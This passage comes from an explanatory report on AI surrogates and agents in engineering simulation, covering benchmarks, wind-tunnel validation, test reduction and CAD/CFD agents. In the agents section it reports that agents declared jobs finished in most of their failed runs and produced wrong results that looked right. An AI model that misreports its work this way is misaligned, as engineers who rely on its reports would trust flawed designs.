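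The size of the effect depends on the change. Sharpe and colleagues calculated that moving the same car between open air, a road surface and a box with solid walls changes the velocities near it by only 3 to 7% of the incoming air speed. Adding a second stream of air from the side changes them by more than 150%.

Most car surrogates don't take the boundary conditions as an input, because the conditions are the same for every car in the training set. If the conditions vary but aren't given as an input, the same inputs have several different right answers, and the best a network can do is predict something like their average. Zhou and colleagues showed this by training a network on delta wings at various angles to the air without giving the angle as an input. Its error was 45%, which fell to 6.8% when they added the angle.

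In AeroZoo, adding the boundary conditions cut GeoTransolver's velocity error from 90% to 15%. In further tests, a network that received only the positions of the boundary surfaces had an error of 52%, worse than assuming uniform flow. Adding labels that marked each surface as an inlet, an outlet, or a wall with or without friction reduced the error to 19%. Adding the speeds and pressures at those surfaces reduced it to 15%, and helped most where two inlets had different flow speeds.

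A model can fail even when its inputs fully describe a new problem. ISLA received every detail of the second inlet but still failed, because none of its training problems included two streams combining. Similarly, a surrogate trained on valves in straight pipes might be accurate for a new valve but inaccurate for a valve from its training set fitted just after a bend, where the water arrives swirling. A user who judges novelty only by the valve's shape could easily miss this. The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of pipework, which requires more simulations.

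### Borrowing from other simulations

Reusing old simulations can reduce the need for new ones. Zhou and colleagues pooled six public datasets of cars and wings and pretrained a single network on all of them. They then trained it a little further on a few examples from a new dataset. Such work aims to build a physics foundation model, a surrogate trained on many kinds of shapes and conditions that works on new ones with little or no further data.

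| New dataset | Pretrained, no examples | Pretrained, 2 examples | Pretrained, 8 examples | Not pretrained, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-like block | 31% | 12% | 9% | 34% |
| Submarine | 52% | 14% | 9% | 33% |
| Combat aircraft | 52% | 11% | 10% | 23% |
| Airliner with flaps and slats extended | 90% | 46% | 33% | 63% |

With no examples, the predictions were too poor to use. Two examples reduced the error on the first three datasets to between 11 and 14%. These figures come from very short training runs, which put the network without pretraining at a disadvantage. When Zhou and colleagues trained both networks ten times longer, the pretrained one needed only four to eight examples to match what the other achieved with 64. At the DrivAerML price, using eight simulations instead of 64 would save about $103,000.

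Pretraining on almost any dataset provides much of this gain. With two or more examples, pretraining on even the worst single dataset beat starting from scratch. The best single dataset often came close to the pooled network, reaching 36% on the airliner with eight examples, against 33% for the pooled network. But an engineer with a new product may not know which old dataset will match it best, and pooling them avoids the choice.

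On DrivAerML itself, the pooled network had an error of 13.4%, nearly three times that of the network trained only on DrivAerML. The pooled network had trained about a sixth as much on those cars, and Zhou and colleagues found that a larger network or longer training recovers most of the lost accuracy. For now, a company with plenty of simulations of one product is probably better off with a network trained only on that product.

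The airliner is the least encouraging case. Its simulations take the most computing of the four sets, so engineers would most like to run fewer of them, but an error of 33% is much too large for design work. All ten datasets in the study also have a single oncoming stream, so the results are little evidence of how models would do on the unfamiliar enclosures that ISLA handled badly.

Models can also be pretrained without simulations. *GeoPT* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from large public libraries of three-dimensional shapes. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that pretraining a network on a version of one obvious task, predicting how far any point in space is from the nearest surface, made it less accurate after training on DrivAerML than no pretraining did. The network grouped the front and back of a car together because their shapes are similar, but air presses on the front and leaves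 a slow, churning wake behind the back.

GeoPT's exercise adds motion by scattering imaginary particles around a shape and giving each one a random velocity. Each particle travels in a straight line and stops if it hits the surface, and the network has to predict where it will be relative to the surface at each moment. Real fluids don't move this way, because their particles push one another aside. But the right answer now depends on direction as well as shape, and calculating it takes very little computing. After more than a million such examples, the network needed 20 to 60% fewer simulations to reach a given accuracy on cars, aircraft, ships and car crashes, and it learned up to twice as fast.

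That is a smaller saving than Zhou and colleagues report, since even 60% fewer simulations is only a 2.5-fold reduction. The comparison is loose because the studies started from different amounts of data. Engineers could presumably combine the two methods by training a model first on shapes, then on old simulations and finally on a few new ones.

### Using the guess to start a solver

A surrogate's estimate can also save time when it isn't accurate enough to rely on, because a solver can use it as a starting guess. A solver for steady flow usually starts by guessing that the air moves at the same velocity everywhere, then corrects that guess until the remaining mismatch with the equations is tiny. Newton's method calculates each correction from how the mismatch responds to small changes in the flow. It is very fast close to the right answer, but from a poor start it can stall or diverge.

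Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, use a surrogate's prediction as the solver's starting point. They tested this on 16,399 flows around 3,405 wing sections, nearly all of them well outside the range of the training shapes. The solver reduced the surrogate's typical squared error by a factor of more than a million, and about 97% of the runs met its strict stopping rule within 12 seconds. In a timed sample of 200 cases, starting from the surrogate's prediction cut the median solver time from 10.1 seconds to under 1.8, a 5.8-fold speed-up. For three-dimensional wings with about 3.5 million cells, the median fell from 472 seconds to 89, and the typical speed-up was 5.2-fold.

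The surrogate does not have to be very good to give the solver a useful starting point. When the surrogate was trained on only about 1,000 examples, 1% of the full set, the solver still finished the wing sections in 2.9 seconds. If the starting point is too poor, the mismatch stays large and the engineer can see that the run has failed, whereas with a surrogate alone the engineer has no such check.

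This mattered when Lei and colleagues used the method to search for better designs. One task was a wing section for a drone flying on Mars, where the thin air put the problem far outside the surrogate's training. For one candidate, the surrogate alone predicted negative drag, meaning the air would push the wing forwards. Two of the six searches that used only the surrogate produced no acceptable design. When the solver corrected each candidate, all six searches succeeded, and the designs were almost as good as those from searches that used only the solver.

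On a more ordinary task, designing a wing section for flight near the speed of sound, a search using only the solver took 14.1 hours. Having the solver correct a surrogate's guess for every candidate made the search 6.7 times faster. Using the surrogate to rank the candidates and correcting only the best four in each round made it 17.3 times faster, cutting the time to 49 minutes, and the final designs had only slightly more drag.

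These speed-ups are far smaller than the factor of 3,600 in the valve example, where a surrogate replaced a ten-hour simulation with a ten-second one. The difference matters less for a team running one simulation after another. Ten such simulations take 100 hours with the solver and would take 20 if the hybrid method made each one five times faster. The team would save 80 hours, compared with almost 100 from the surrogate alone, and would get answers as accurate as the solver's. The surrogate's extra speed matters mainly when the team wants to look at thousands of designs.

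Lei and colleagues note that the converged answers still contain the solver's errors, including those from its approximate treatment of turbulence. The method applies to steady flow. A simulation that follows eddies through time has to run long enough to average them, whatever its starting point, so the method would presumably save less there.

### A few hundred simulations of one product

Many companies want to improve a product whose general form they already know. They don't have thousands of simulations, and they don't need a model that handles every possible shape. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) reports that surrogates in industry typically train on tens to a few hundred simulations, while researchers often assume thousands in academic tests. The study ranked 66 models, some of which generate shapes rather than predict physics, using training sets of several sizes. Its nine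 datasets included wheels, brackets and cars. A model's reputation on large datasets was a poor guide to how it did on small ones, since the best model changed with the amount of data in six of the seven tasks. No model came first in more than one task.

Similarly, in the car simulations, ISLA beat Transolver and GeoTransolver on the smallest DrivAerML training set, but all three had nearly the same error when trained on 400 cars. A company with 50 simulations should therefore test several networks on its own data before choosing one, though the choice probably matters less with several hundred.

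*Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from IBM and the race-car maker Dallara, gives a good example of a specialist surrogate, a network trained and tested on 625 simulations of a simplified Le Mans car. Each version of the car appears in six conditions, such as driving straight or cornering, so the set covers only about 100 shapes. The network's average error was 0.6% for drag and 0.7% for downforce, the force that presses the car onto the road.

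Part of this accuracy comes from how the network handles thin parts. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wing are close together in space, but the air pressure on them can be very different. A network that works only from positions tends to predict pressures that are too similar. The IBM network follows the connections in the mesh, where the two points are far apart because a path along the surface has to go around the edge. Transolver, which works from positions, had errors of 1.2% for both forces on the same cars.

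Dallara set separate accuracy requirements in advance for each of the car's 20 parts. The network's drag predictions were accurate enough for exploring early ideas on all 20 parts, and on 18 they also met the stricter standard for replacing the solver in some design phases. The limits are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were. The network still tended to smooth out sharp changes in pressure, such as those around a small whirl of air on the front splitter, a flat panel low on the nose.

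The engineers tried the network on the angle of the rear diffuser, the upward-sloping section of floor at the back of the car. In seconds, it predicted drag and downforce over the whole range of angles. Beyond about 2 degrees, increasing the angle kept adding drag but added little downforce, so the best setting was between 1 and 2 degrees. Solver runs closely matched the predictions except near 4 degrees, where the training set had no examples.

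This is close to the ideal use of a surrogate, since Dallara chose the parameters that would vary and built the training set to cover them. The surrogate is worth building only if the team would otherwise have run more than about 625 simulations. Race-car designers may well run that many, because they test many small changes in many driving conditions. A firm that designs one pump a year probably would not, so a surrogate would probably be worthwhile only if the firm could start from a pretrained network and add a few dozen simulations of its own.

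### Faster than what?

Reported speed-ups also depend on which solver researchers use for comparison. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 had used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison method that was easier to beat than it should have been. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often did not report negative results.

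Suppose a surrogate takes one second with 5% error, while a solver takes 1,000 seconds with 0.1% error. If the same solver could reach 5% error in ten seconds on a coarser mesh, the surrogate is only ten times faster at that accuracy, rather than 1,000 times.

Testing has improved since then. CarBench and PhysicsBench each test every model with the same procedure, and PhysicsBench also publishes the results of each run. AeroZoo fixes 22 ways of dividing its problems into training and test sets and requires researchers to report how many training runs they did. It also includes the uniform-flow guess, which exposed the failures on new enclosures. An error of 26% might have looked like a modest success without the guess's 24% error for comparison.

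These benchmarks mainly compare networks with one another, whereas McGreivy and Hakim criticized comparisons between networks and solvers. Lei and colleagues come closer to addressing that criticism. They timed their method against the same solver with the same stopping rule, and also tested a simpler alternative, starting from the most similar simulation in the training set. For wing sections, this alternative took 9.2 seconds, hardly better than the 10.1 seconds from a uniform start, so the network clearly helped.

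The Dallara comparison is less strict. It compares a few seconds on one GPU with the tens of thousands of core-hours that a full set of simulations would need. It leaves out the 625 simulations used to develop the network and includes no timing for a coarser simulation with an error of around 0.6%.

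## What can simulation not settle without physical tests?

A surrogate that matched its solver perfectly would also repeat the solver's mistakes. Accuracy figures like those in CarBench (Elrefaie and colleagues) can't reveal such mistakes because they compare networks with the simulations behind their training data. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on 2,300 simulations of an airliner's wing and body matched the solver's lift and drag almost exactly. But its pressures differed noticeably from those measured on a real model in a wind tunnel, especially around the shock wave, the sudden jump in pressure that forms over a wing at close to the speed of sound.

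Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which they can do with only a computer. To validate it, they have to compare its predictions with physical measurements of a real object.

### Where the errors come from

In airflow simulations, the main source of error is the approximate formula for turbulence. The air near the front of a wing often flows smoothly at first and becomes turbulent further back, at a point that depends on slight roughness and disturbances that the mesh leaves out. Shock waves are also hard to simulate. On a standard wing section in *LGFNet* (2026), the wind tunnel data showed a steep pressure jump about halfway along the upper surface, while the simulation gave a gentler slope.

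In solid parts, the equations for stress are well established, but many of the numbers that go into them come from tests. The simplest formula for wear is:

volume worn away = k × contact force × sliding distance

Engineers usually have to measure the number k in wear tests. If the true k for a valve's seal is double the assumed one, the seal wears out in half the predicted number of openings.

Fatigue is the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, and a small error in the simulated stress can cause a larger error in a part's predicted fatigue life. If life falls with the fifth power of stress, a part whose real stress is 10% higher than simulated will break after about 62% of the predicted cycles. Cracks also tend to start at tiny flaws that aren't in the drawing, so parts made to the same drawing can last for very different numbers of cycles.

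A joint's strength depends on how well somebody glued, welded or bolted it. Aerospace America describes a simulation that correctly predicted how and when a bonded aircraft joint would fail, but engineers had first measured the bond's properties in tests. Combustion is even harder to simulate, because a flame is often thinner than a mesh cell and fuel can burn through hundreds of chemical reactions. Engineers usually simulate a simplified set of those reactions.

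A built part also differs from its drawing. Kulkarni and colleagues simulated the wing in its nominal shape, but in a wind tunnel, air loads bend the model's wingtip by about 25 millimetres and twist it by half a degree. For HiLiftAeroML, Ashton and colleagues deliberately simulated the reference design rather than a particular wind-tunnel model, and simplified the hardware details. That made the design easier to vary, but a surrogate trained on the results predicts the flow around an idealised aircraft.

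### How much do aircraft simulations disagree?

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) runs workshops where many teams simulate the same aircraft and compare their results. The fifth high-lift workshop, in August 2024, covered wings set up for landing. The main measure was the lift coefficient, which is lift divided by both the wing area and the pressure of the oncoming air.

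One verification exercise used a plain wing and body with no wind tunnel data. According to the High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024), well-run RANS codes with the same turbulence model gave lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080. Including other turbulence models and poorer meshes widened the range to 1.065 to 1.085. Codes that follow the larger eddies differed by about 0.1. The committee would expect two wind tunnels to agree within 0.01.

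The harder exercises added slats, then flaps, then an engine housing. The table gives the workshop's measure of scatter in the lift coefficient, which is 2√3 times the standard deviation. This would equal the full width of the range if the answers were spread evenly across it.

| Parts added to the wing | RANS, low angle | RANS, near maximum lift | Larger eddies followed, low angle | Larger eddies followed, near maximum lift |
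|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slats | 0.048 | 0.47 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | 0.077 | 0.67 | 0.148 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and engine housing | 0.097 | 0.47 | 0.167 | 0.19 |

The last two columns show results from wall-modelled large-eddy simulation, the same general method that produced HiLiftAeroML. Near maximum lift, even these codes differed by 15 to 19 times the amount expected between two wind tunnels.

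The committee describes in words how far the simulations were from the tunnel measurements, but gives no single figure. With only slats fitted, the median answer from the wall-modelled codes was extremely accurate near maximum lift. Adding flaps made every method less accurate. At low angles, RANS codes then tended to predict too little lift, while a group of the wall-modelled codes predicted too much. Past the point of maximum lift, every RANS result wrongly showed air breaking away behind the slat brackets, while the wall-modelled codes gave more realistic flow patterns.

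Not all of these predictions were blind, because the organisers had provided tunnel data for the first two layouts in October 2023, ten months before the workshop. Some teams got much closer to the measured maximum lift by treating the flow over the slats as smooth, but the committee was not sure that this would work for an aircraft that had no test results. The committee also saw no obvious improvement since the previous workshop in how well simulations of the full landing layout matched the tunnel data, and it wrote that scatter between codes is "not going away over time".

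Some of the scatter comes from how the simulations are coded and run rather than from the physics. A High Lift Prediction Workshop (2024) presentation reports that only 32% of entries in an earlier workshop passed a check that a common turbulence formula had been programmed correctly. It also lists coarse meshes and unfinished runs as causes. AI agents could plausibly fix many of these faults, but choosing the right turbulence formula still takes measurements.

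Simulations do much better in cruise, where the air mostly stays attached to the wing. The AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update* (2024) calls accurate drag prediction for a known shape "generally achievable" in this kind of steady flow. The landing results matter because maximum lift helps determine how slowly an aircraft can fly, and therefore how much runway it needs.

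### When codes agree and are still wrong

Car simulations often come close to wind-tunnel measurements of total drag. For one car in *DrivAerStar* (2025), the simulated drag coefficient was 0.2749 and the measured one was 0.278, a difference of about 1%. But designers usually need to know how much a small design change would reduce drag, and a 1% error in the total can be as large as that reduction.

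*SHIFT-Truck* (2026) compares simulations of a pickup truck with wind tunnel tests and with another group's simulations. Removing the airdam, a strip below the front bumper, raised the drag coefficient by 0.0349 in the new simulations and 0.035 in the other group's, but by only 0.028 in the tunnel. The simulations agreed with each other but overstated the effect by about a quarter. Similarly, in *DrivAerRim* (2026), the best of four turbulence formulas predicted a drag saving of about 0.010 from a change to a car, but the saving was 0.007 in Volvo's wind tunnel.

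The gap between the truck simulations and the wind tunnel results may not come entirely from the simulations, because a wind tunnel also only approximates the open road. The tunnel had a nozzle, supports and a collector, and the truck filled 12% of the nozzle's area. In the simulations, the truck filled 0.18% of a much larger space.

*A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data* (Hetmann and Mockett, 2026) describes a score that the organisers of a car-simulation workshop use to help separate scatter among simulations from error they share. The score is a simulation's distance from the measurement divided by the typical spread among all the simulations. If the spread is 0.002 and a simulation is 0.007 away from the wind tunnel measurement, its score is 3.5. If most of the simulations score about that much on the same side of the measurement, they share an error that averaging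 would not remove. The workshop also scores the predicted difference between two versions of the car separately, because a code can get the total for each version nearly right and still get the difference wrong.

Hetmann and Mockett note that no agreed standard exists for how accurate a simulation of this car needs to be. A low score therefore means only that a simulation did well compared with the other entries.

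### Correcting many simulations with a few tests

If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, a few tests can correct thousands of its predictions. The best-known formula for this comes from the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan:

measured(x) = r × simulated(x) + d(x)

Here x is the design and the test conditions, such as how far a valve opens. Simulated(x) is the answer from the solver or surrogate, and measured(x) is the test result, ignoring random noise. The scale factor r is the same for every x and corrects errors proportional to the simulated answer. The discrepancy d(x) is the error that remains after scaling, which can vary with x.

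Suppose engineers simulate the flow through the valve at five openings and then measure it on a rig.

| Opening | Simulated flow (litres a minute) | Measured flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| 4 mm | 110 | 94 | 95 |
| 6 mm | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 mm | 210 | 184 | 185 |
| 10 mm | 260 | 231 | 230 |

The simulator overestimates the flow by 9 to 29 litres. With so few tests, it is sensible to keep d constant. The squared errors are smallest when r = 0.9 and d = −4, which brings the corrected flows within one litre of the measurements. At 9 mm, which nobody tested, the simulator gives 235 litres and the corrected prediction is 0.9 × 235 − 4 = 207.5 litres.

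The correction changes the design. The valve has to pass 200 litres a minute. The uncorrected simulation predicts that a 7.6 mm opening is enough, but a valve with that opening would pass only about 176 litres a minute. The corrected model gives an opening of 8.7 mm. Five tests are enough here because the simulator already gets the shape of the curve right.

Kulkarni and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They used wind-tunnel measurements from a paint whose glow changes with air pressure, which gives readings over most of the wing at once. The data covered 18 conditions, with nine angles at each of two speeds. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small second network on 14 of the conditions to predict the measured pressures from the original network's internal description of the flow. This is more flexible than the Kennedy and O'Hagan formula because the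 second network can learn corrections other than a simple scaling plus an offset.

On the other four conditions, the average error was 2.3 to 2.7% of the range of measured pressures. The corrected network explained 92 to 97% of the variation in pressure over the wing. Estimates made directly from tests at neighbouring angles explained only 76 to 87%, so the simulations added useful information. The two conditions at 1.5 degrees also served for validation during development, so the two at 3 degrees are the stricter test.

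Much of the work was aligning the data. The paint measurements came on a different grid from the simulations and without a fixed set of coordinates. When Kulkarni and colleagues matched the two surfaces, the share of variation that the neighbouring tests explained rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, about as much as the second network usually added. A company would probably have to do the same work before it could use archived test results.

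### Outside the tested region

A correction can fail outside the tested conditions if the simulator's error changes there. Suppose all five valve tests used ordinary mains pressure, and a customer installs the valve in a system with four times the pressure difference. Flow through a valve normally rises with the square root of the pressure difference, so at 10 mm the simulator gives 520 litres and the corrected prediction is 464. But at that pressure some of the water may turn to vapour in the gap, and the bubbles can limit the flow. If the simulation leaves out vapour and the real limit is 350 litres, the corrected prediction is about a third too high.

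None of the five tests would have revealed the problem. The opening was well inside the tested range, and nobody had thought to include pressure in x. More elaborate versions of the method put an error band around d(x) that widens with distance from the tested values, but the band accounts only for the variables in x.

The wing correction has the same limits. Kulkarni and colleagues tested it at only two speeds, and only at angles between ones they had measured. The paint data came from a single wing shape, although the original network covers many. It is an open question whether the correction works on a different wing, which is what a designer would most want to know.

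Researchers can also put the correction inside the solver by training its turbulence formula on data. In *Data-driven Augmentation of a Turbulence Model in Three dimensional Separated Flows* (2025), this training cut the error in maximum lift for an aircraft with slats and flaps by nearly half compared with an earlier version of the formula. The training helped less where the flow no longer resembled the training case.

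The safest remedy is to test near the edges of the range where the product will be used. Finding the cause of the discrepancy also helps. If part of the wing's discrepancy comes from bending, engineers can simulate the bent wing. They then need a smaller correction and have a reason to expect it to work at other speeds.

### Can a model be more accurate than its simulations?

Jacomo Corbo, the head of PhysicsX, argues that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, engineers often struggle to find out why and fix it. He says that adding a few experimental results to a neural network's training is much easier, and nobody has to know where the simulation went wrong. His argument appears in *AI Models Trained on Physics Are Changing Engineering*, an article by IEEE Spectrum editor Genkina.

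The wing results support this within the measured range, since the corrected network matched the tunnel measurements better than the network trained only on simulations. But a correction that nobody understands is hard to trust in new conditions. PhysicsX also has a commercial interest in the stronger version of the claim. Corbo wants to remove conventional simulation from the workflow altogether, whereas Thomas von Tschammer of Neural Concept, which also sells AI design tools, told Genkina that AI will never fully replace it.

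General Motors uses both AI and wind tunnels, at different stages of design. Its aerodynamics specialists used to take about two weeks to simulate a new body shape and report the drag to the designers. A network trained on the company's simulations now estimates the drag in minutes, so the two groups can change the shape together as they talk. Rene Strauss, a director of engineering there, says accuracy is not a huge concern at that stage because the details get settled later. Close to launch, when the drag figure helps determine the official fuel economy on the car's label, GM tests a physical car in a wind tunnel.

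This is consistent with Corbo. A tuned network might well predict the drag of a familiar kind of car better than a simulation does, but GM would still have good reason to measure the final version, because the official figure describes a particular product. A network can't detect a badly fitting panel that is missing from its input. Once the car exists, a tunnel test also costs little compared with launching a new model. Aviation law also requires physical tests for many purposes.

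The final wind tunnel test also makes it safer to use the network early on. If the network's prediction for a shape was slightly off, GM finds out before it prints the label, though a large error would be expensive to fix by then.

### Choosing which tests to run

AI may save more time by reducing the number of tests than by replacing them. If a model gives an uncertainty with each prediction, engineers can use it to choose the test that would improve the model most, or the one most likely to change their decision. After the five valve tests, for instance, another at 4 mm would be nearly useless. A test at 8.7 mm would show whether the valve really passes 200 litres, and one at a higher pressure might reveal the vapour problem.

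Companies already sell such tools. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out computing power, launched a service in September 2026 that includes software for "test reduction", according to *The most common failure isn't a bad model* (Isenberg, 2026). CoreWeave's named customers include Nissan and the Aston Martin Formula One team. The company says it has used the approach in more than 100 projects, but independent counts of the tests saved are hard to find.

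The wing study gives a rough idea of how many measurements a team could skip. Fourteen conditions were enough to predict four others fairly well, so a team that accepted errors of 2 to 3% could have skipped 22% of its measurements. That would save little time, because the skipped tunnel readings are few and quick, but skipping long wear tests would save far more.

Choosing tests one at a time can also slow a project down. Suppose the team wants the thinnest seal that survives 100,000 openings, has 16 thicknesses to choose from, and already knows that the thickest survives. Testing the other 15 on ten rigs takes two rounds, or 23 days. A program that tests the middle of the remaining range each time needs only four tests, but each has to wait for the previous one to finish, so they take 46 days.

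A better plan is to run three tests at once, spaced to divide the range into four, and then three more inside the quarter that contains the answer. This takes six tests and 23 days. At $2,300 a test, it saves about $20,700 compared with testing all 15, but the project finishes no sooner. The example assumes that every thicker seal lasts longer and that each test gives a clear result. Differences between supposedly identical valves would mean repeating some of the tests.

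This simple search doesn't need AI. A trained model becomes useful when a design has many interacting dimensions and materials, so nobody can rank the options from worst to best. A team with available rigs might then use the model to choose better tests for each round and need fewer rounds, even if the total number of tests stays the same.

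## How much engineering design can AI systems do today?

Besides picking the next test, an engineering agent makes many of the other decisions in the engineering loop. In public tests during 2026, agents set up most textbook simulations correctly and finished a fair share of small jobs inside a single design program, but they rarely produced a complete design that met every requirement. Private companies report much better results. The boldest claim comes from Prometheus, whose leaders say its system does design work in 12 hours that used to take a team six to nine months.

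### How an engineering agent works

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 written briefs for mechanical parts and structures. One brief is for the frame of a single-seat off-road car, built from steel tubes 25.4 mm across. In a crash or rollover, the stress in the tubes must stay below 246.7 megapascals, and the frame near the driver's helmet must move no more than 25 mm. The frame must also carry at least 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling.

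The agent is a language model running inside an ordinary coding tool, and it works in a loop.

1. It reads the brief and can write a plan that lists the materials, the loads and the places where parts have to fit together.
2. It writes a program that builds the shape, using commands that draw a circle, stretch it into a tube or cut a hole. Running the program produces a 3D file that normal design software can open.
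3. It can ask for 21 pictures of the result, including close-ups and x-ray views, and fix the mistakes it sees.
4. A separate program divides the shape into a mesh and runs a solver for stress and bending. Engineers call this finite element analysis.
5. The agent receives a list of the requirements that the design failed, changes its program and submits again.

Writing the geometry as code uses what language models are good at. To thicken a wall, the agent changes one number and reruns the program, whereas a person might click through several menus.

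Eight combinations of model and effort setting each made a first attempt at all 50 briefs. None of the 400 designs met every requirement, and the best combination met about 20% of the requirements on average. After one round of solver feedback, one of the 400 revised designs passed. Son and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 up to ten attempts per brief and increasingly detailed solver reports. The average share of requirements met rose from 38.8% to 60.5%, and nine of the 50 designs passed. Each brief took 68 minutes of model time.

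Only three of those nine designs passed mainly because the agent improved the structure. One of the three was a steel column that started out too slender and became a braced box with four uprights. Two others passed after the agent simplified shapes that the solver had trouble with. Three more had mostly the right physics from the start but lacked labels that the checking program needed. The ninth, a spacecraft panel, was strong enough but more than ten times too heavy until the agent modelled it as a lightweight sandwich. Some of the 41 failures may also have been due more to labels than to weak structures.

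*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader benchmark of 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering mechanical parts, buildings, circuit boards, machining and 3D graphics. Seven models tried a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the tasks. Models released since then would probably do better.

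Agents did worst when they had to pass work from one program to another, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the next program opened it, and in another, a file of circuit-board measurements had the wrong column name. Four of these tasks also came in a version that let the agent choose its own software and skip the prescribed intermediate files. All 28 runs of the original version failed, but 13 of 28 runs of the freer version succeeded, so the agents could often reach the engineering goal in their own way. In a real company they might not have that freedom, because other teams and suppliers need files in a particular format.

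Agents are also bad at noticing their own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the job finished in 87% of its failures, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. One agent cut a tiny fluid channel into the wrong face of a part. In software, a test suite would catch many such mistakes. Gao and colleagues had equivalent checks, but engineers had to specify them separately for every task. A company that wants to leave an agent running overnight would have to specify checks for its own products too.

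### Simulations that run but give wrong answers

Engineers set up simulations in OpenFOAM, a widely used free program for simulating fluid flow, mostly by writing text files that describe the mesh, the fluid, the boundaries and the solver settings. This is close to programming, so coding agents should be good at it. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) tested general coding agents on 110 cases like those in OpenFOAM's tutorials. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 96.4% of them. A specialised agent with separate planning, writing and reviewing modules had scored 88.2% in its developers' own tests.

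The general agent's success depended mostly on having the tutorials and being able to call OpenFOAM's tools repeatedly. It solved 80.9% without the tutorials, and 71.8% when it could call the tools only twice, roughly enough to build a mesh and run the solver once. Instructions to reflect on its own work did not improve its results. If general coding agents are enough for this job, engineers will benefit from each new coding model almost immediately.

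Scores drop sharply when tasks are less like the tutorials and grading is stricter. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set 100 harder tasks, including simulations of pumps, rising bubbles and supersonic jets. It accepted a result only if the run finished, the calculation was numerically sound, and the requested quantities met set criteria, such as agreeing with a hidden reference simulation. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 simulations of wind around buildings, recalculating each reported number from the raw output and comparing it with a reference.

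| Agent and tasks | Number of tasks | Finished | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam, existing benchmark | 126 | 123 | 52 |
| EasyFoam, harder tasks | 100 | 72 | 6 |
| Best of three earlier agents, harder tasks | 100 | 27 | 0 |
| General agent, urban wind | 30 | 28 | 6 |

For urban wind, "finished" means the agent earned at least as many points as a complete set of files and records is worth, and "usable" means it got some credit for its numbers.

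The existing benchmark in the first row includes the 110 cases that Shi and Zhang used. EasyFoam's 41% is far below 96% partly because Yin and colleagues graded more strictly and partly because they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model. A stronger model would probably have done better on the harder tasks too.

Most of the wrong answers looked right. On the harder tasks, 56 of EasyFoam's simulations were numerically sound but unacceptable. In 51 of those, the agent had extracted the requested quantities, but at least one, such as a flow rate or the shape of a bubble, was wrong. In a simpler case, an agent copied a tutorial's rule for stopping early, so the solver exited normally after 145 of the 500 required steps. EasyFoam found and deleted the rule, but a version without the repair step left it in place.

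Some of the failures may be unfair, since expert teams also get different answers for the same aircraft. But when Yin and colleagues doubled the permitted errors, few additional results passed.

Better checking helps a lot, even with the same language model. Qu and colleagues added a program that checks the agent's settings and reported numbers against the task's requirements while the agent works. Usable results rose from 6 to 17, and the agent used 12.9% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In Yin and colleagues' study, a second agent studied past failures and rewrote EasyFoam's instructions, which raised accepted results from 2 to 5 on 25 hard tasks it had not seen. This work happens entirely on computers, so it could improve about as fast as software has.

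### A million drawings without a human designer

AI developers have few good examples of design work to train on. Companies keep their drawings private, and the large public collections mostly contain finished shapes without the steps that produced them. A finished shape is a bit like a compiled program without its source code, because people can use it but will struggle to change it. The public collections that do record the steps are smaller or cover only the simplest operations.

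In *Zero-to-CAD*, Ataei, Askari and colleagues (2026) at Autodesk, which sells design software, made 999,633 programs that each build a 3D part, without using any human drawings. A language model first wrote short descriptions of parts in 65 categories, such as brackets, gears and housings. For each description, it wrote a program, ran it, read the error messages, looked up commands in the manual and tried again. The team kept a program only if it produced a single connected solid with at least seven faces and exported correctly to two standard file formats. About 22% of the designs passed on the first attempt, and the median design took three attempts.

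This took very little computing power. The work ran for about a week on 2 to 80 otherwise idle GPUs, plus up to 3,000 ordinary processor cores. Even if all 80 GPUs had run all week, they would have used 13,440 GPU-hours, or 48 seconds of GPU time per part. The same GPU time would be enough for about 38 of the airliner simulations in HiLiftAeroML.

To test whether the data was useful, Ataei and colleagues trained a small model to look at eight pictures of a part and write a program that rebuilds it. They measured the overlap between the rebuilt part and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. On new parts from the same collection, the small model's average overlap was 0.75, compared with about 0.49 for GPT-5.2, a much larger general model. On parts designed by people, its average was 0.38, only slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.34 to 0.35, and GPT-5.2 with high effort produced a valid shape more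 often.

The checks cover only geometry. They don't show whether a bracket would hold its load, because the descriptions don't include loads. They also don't show whether a factory could make the part, since the rules for casting differ from those for machining. Ataei and colleagues say that checking this for a million parts would need a fast checking program for each manufacturing process. A model trained on the collection can therefore learn how to draw parts, but much less about whether they would work or could be made.

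### Prometheus

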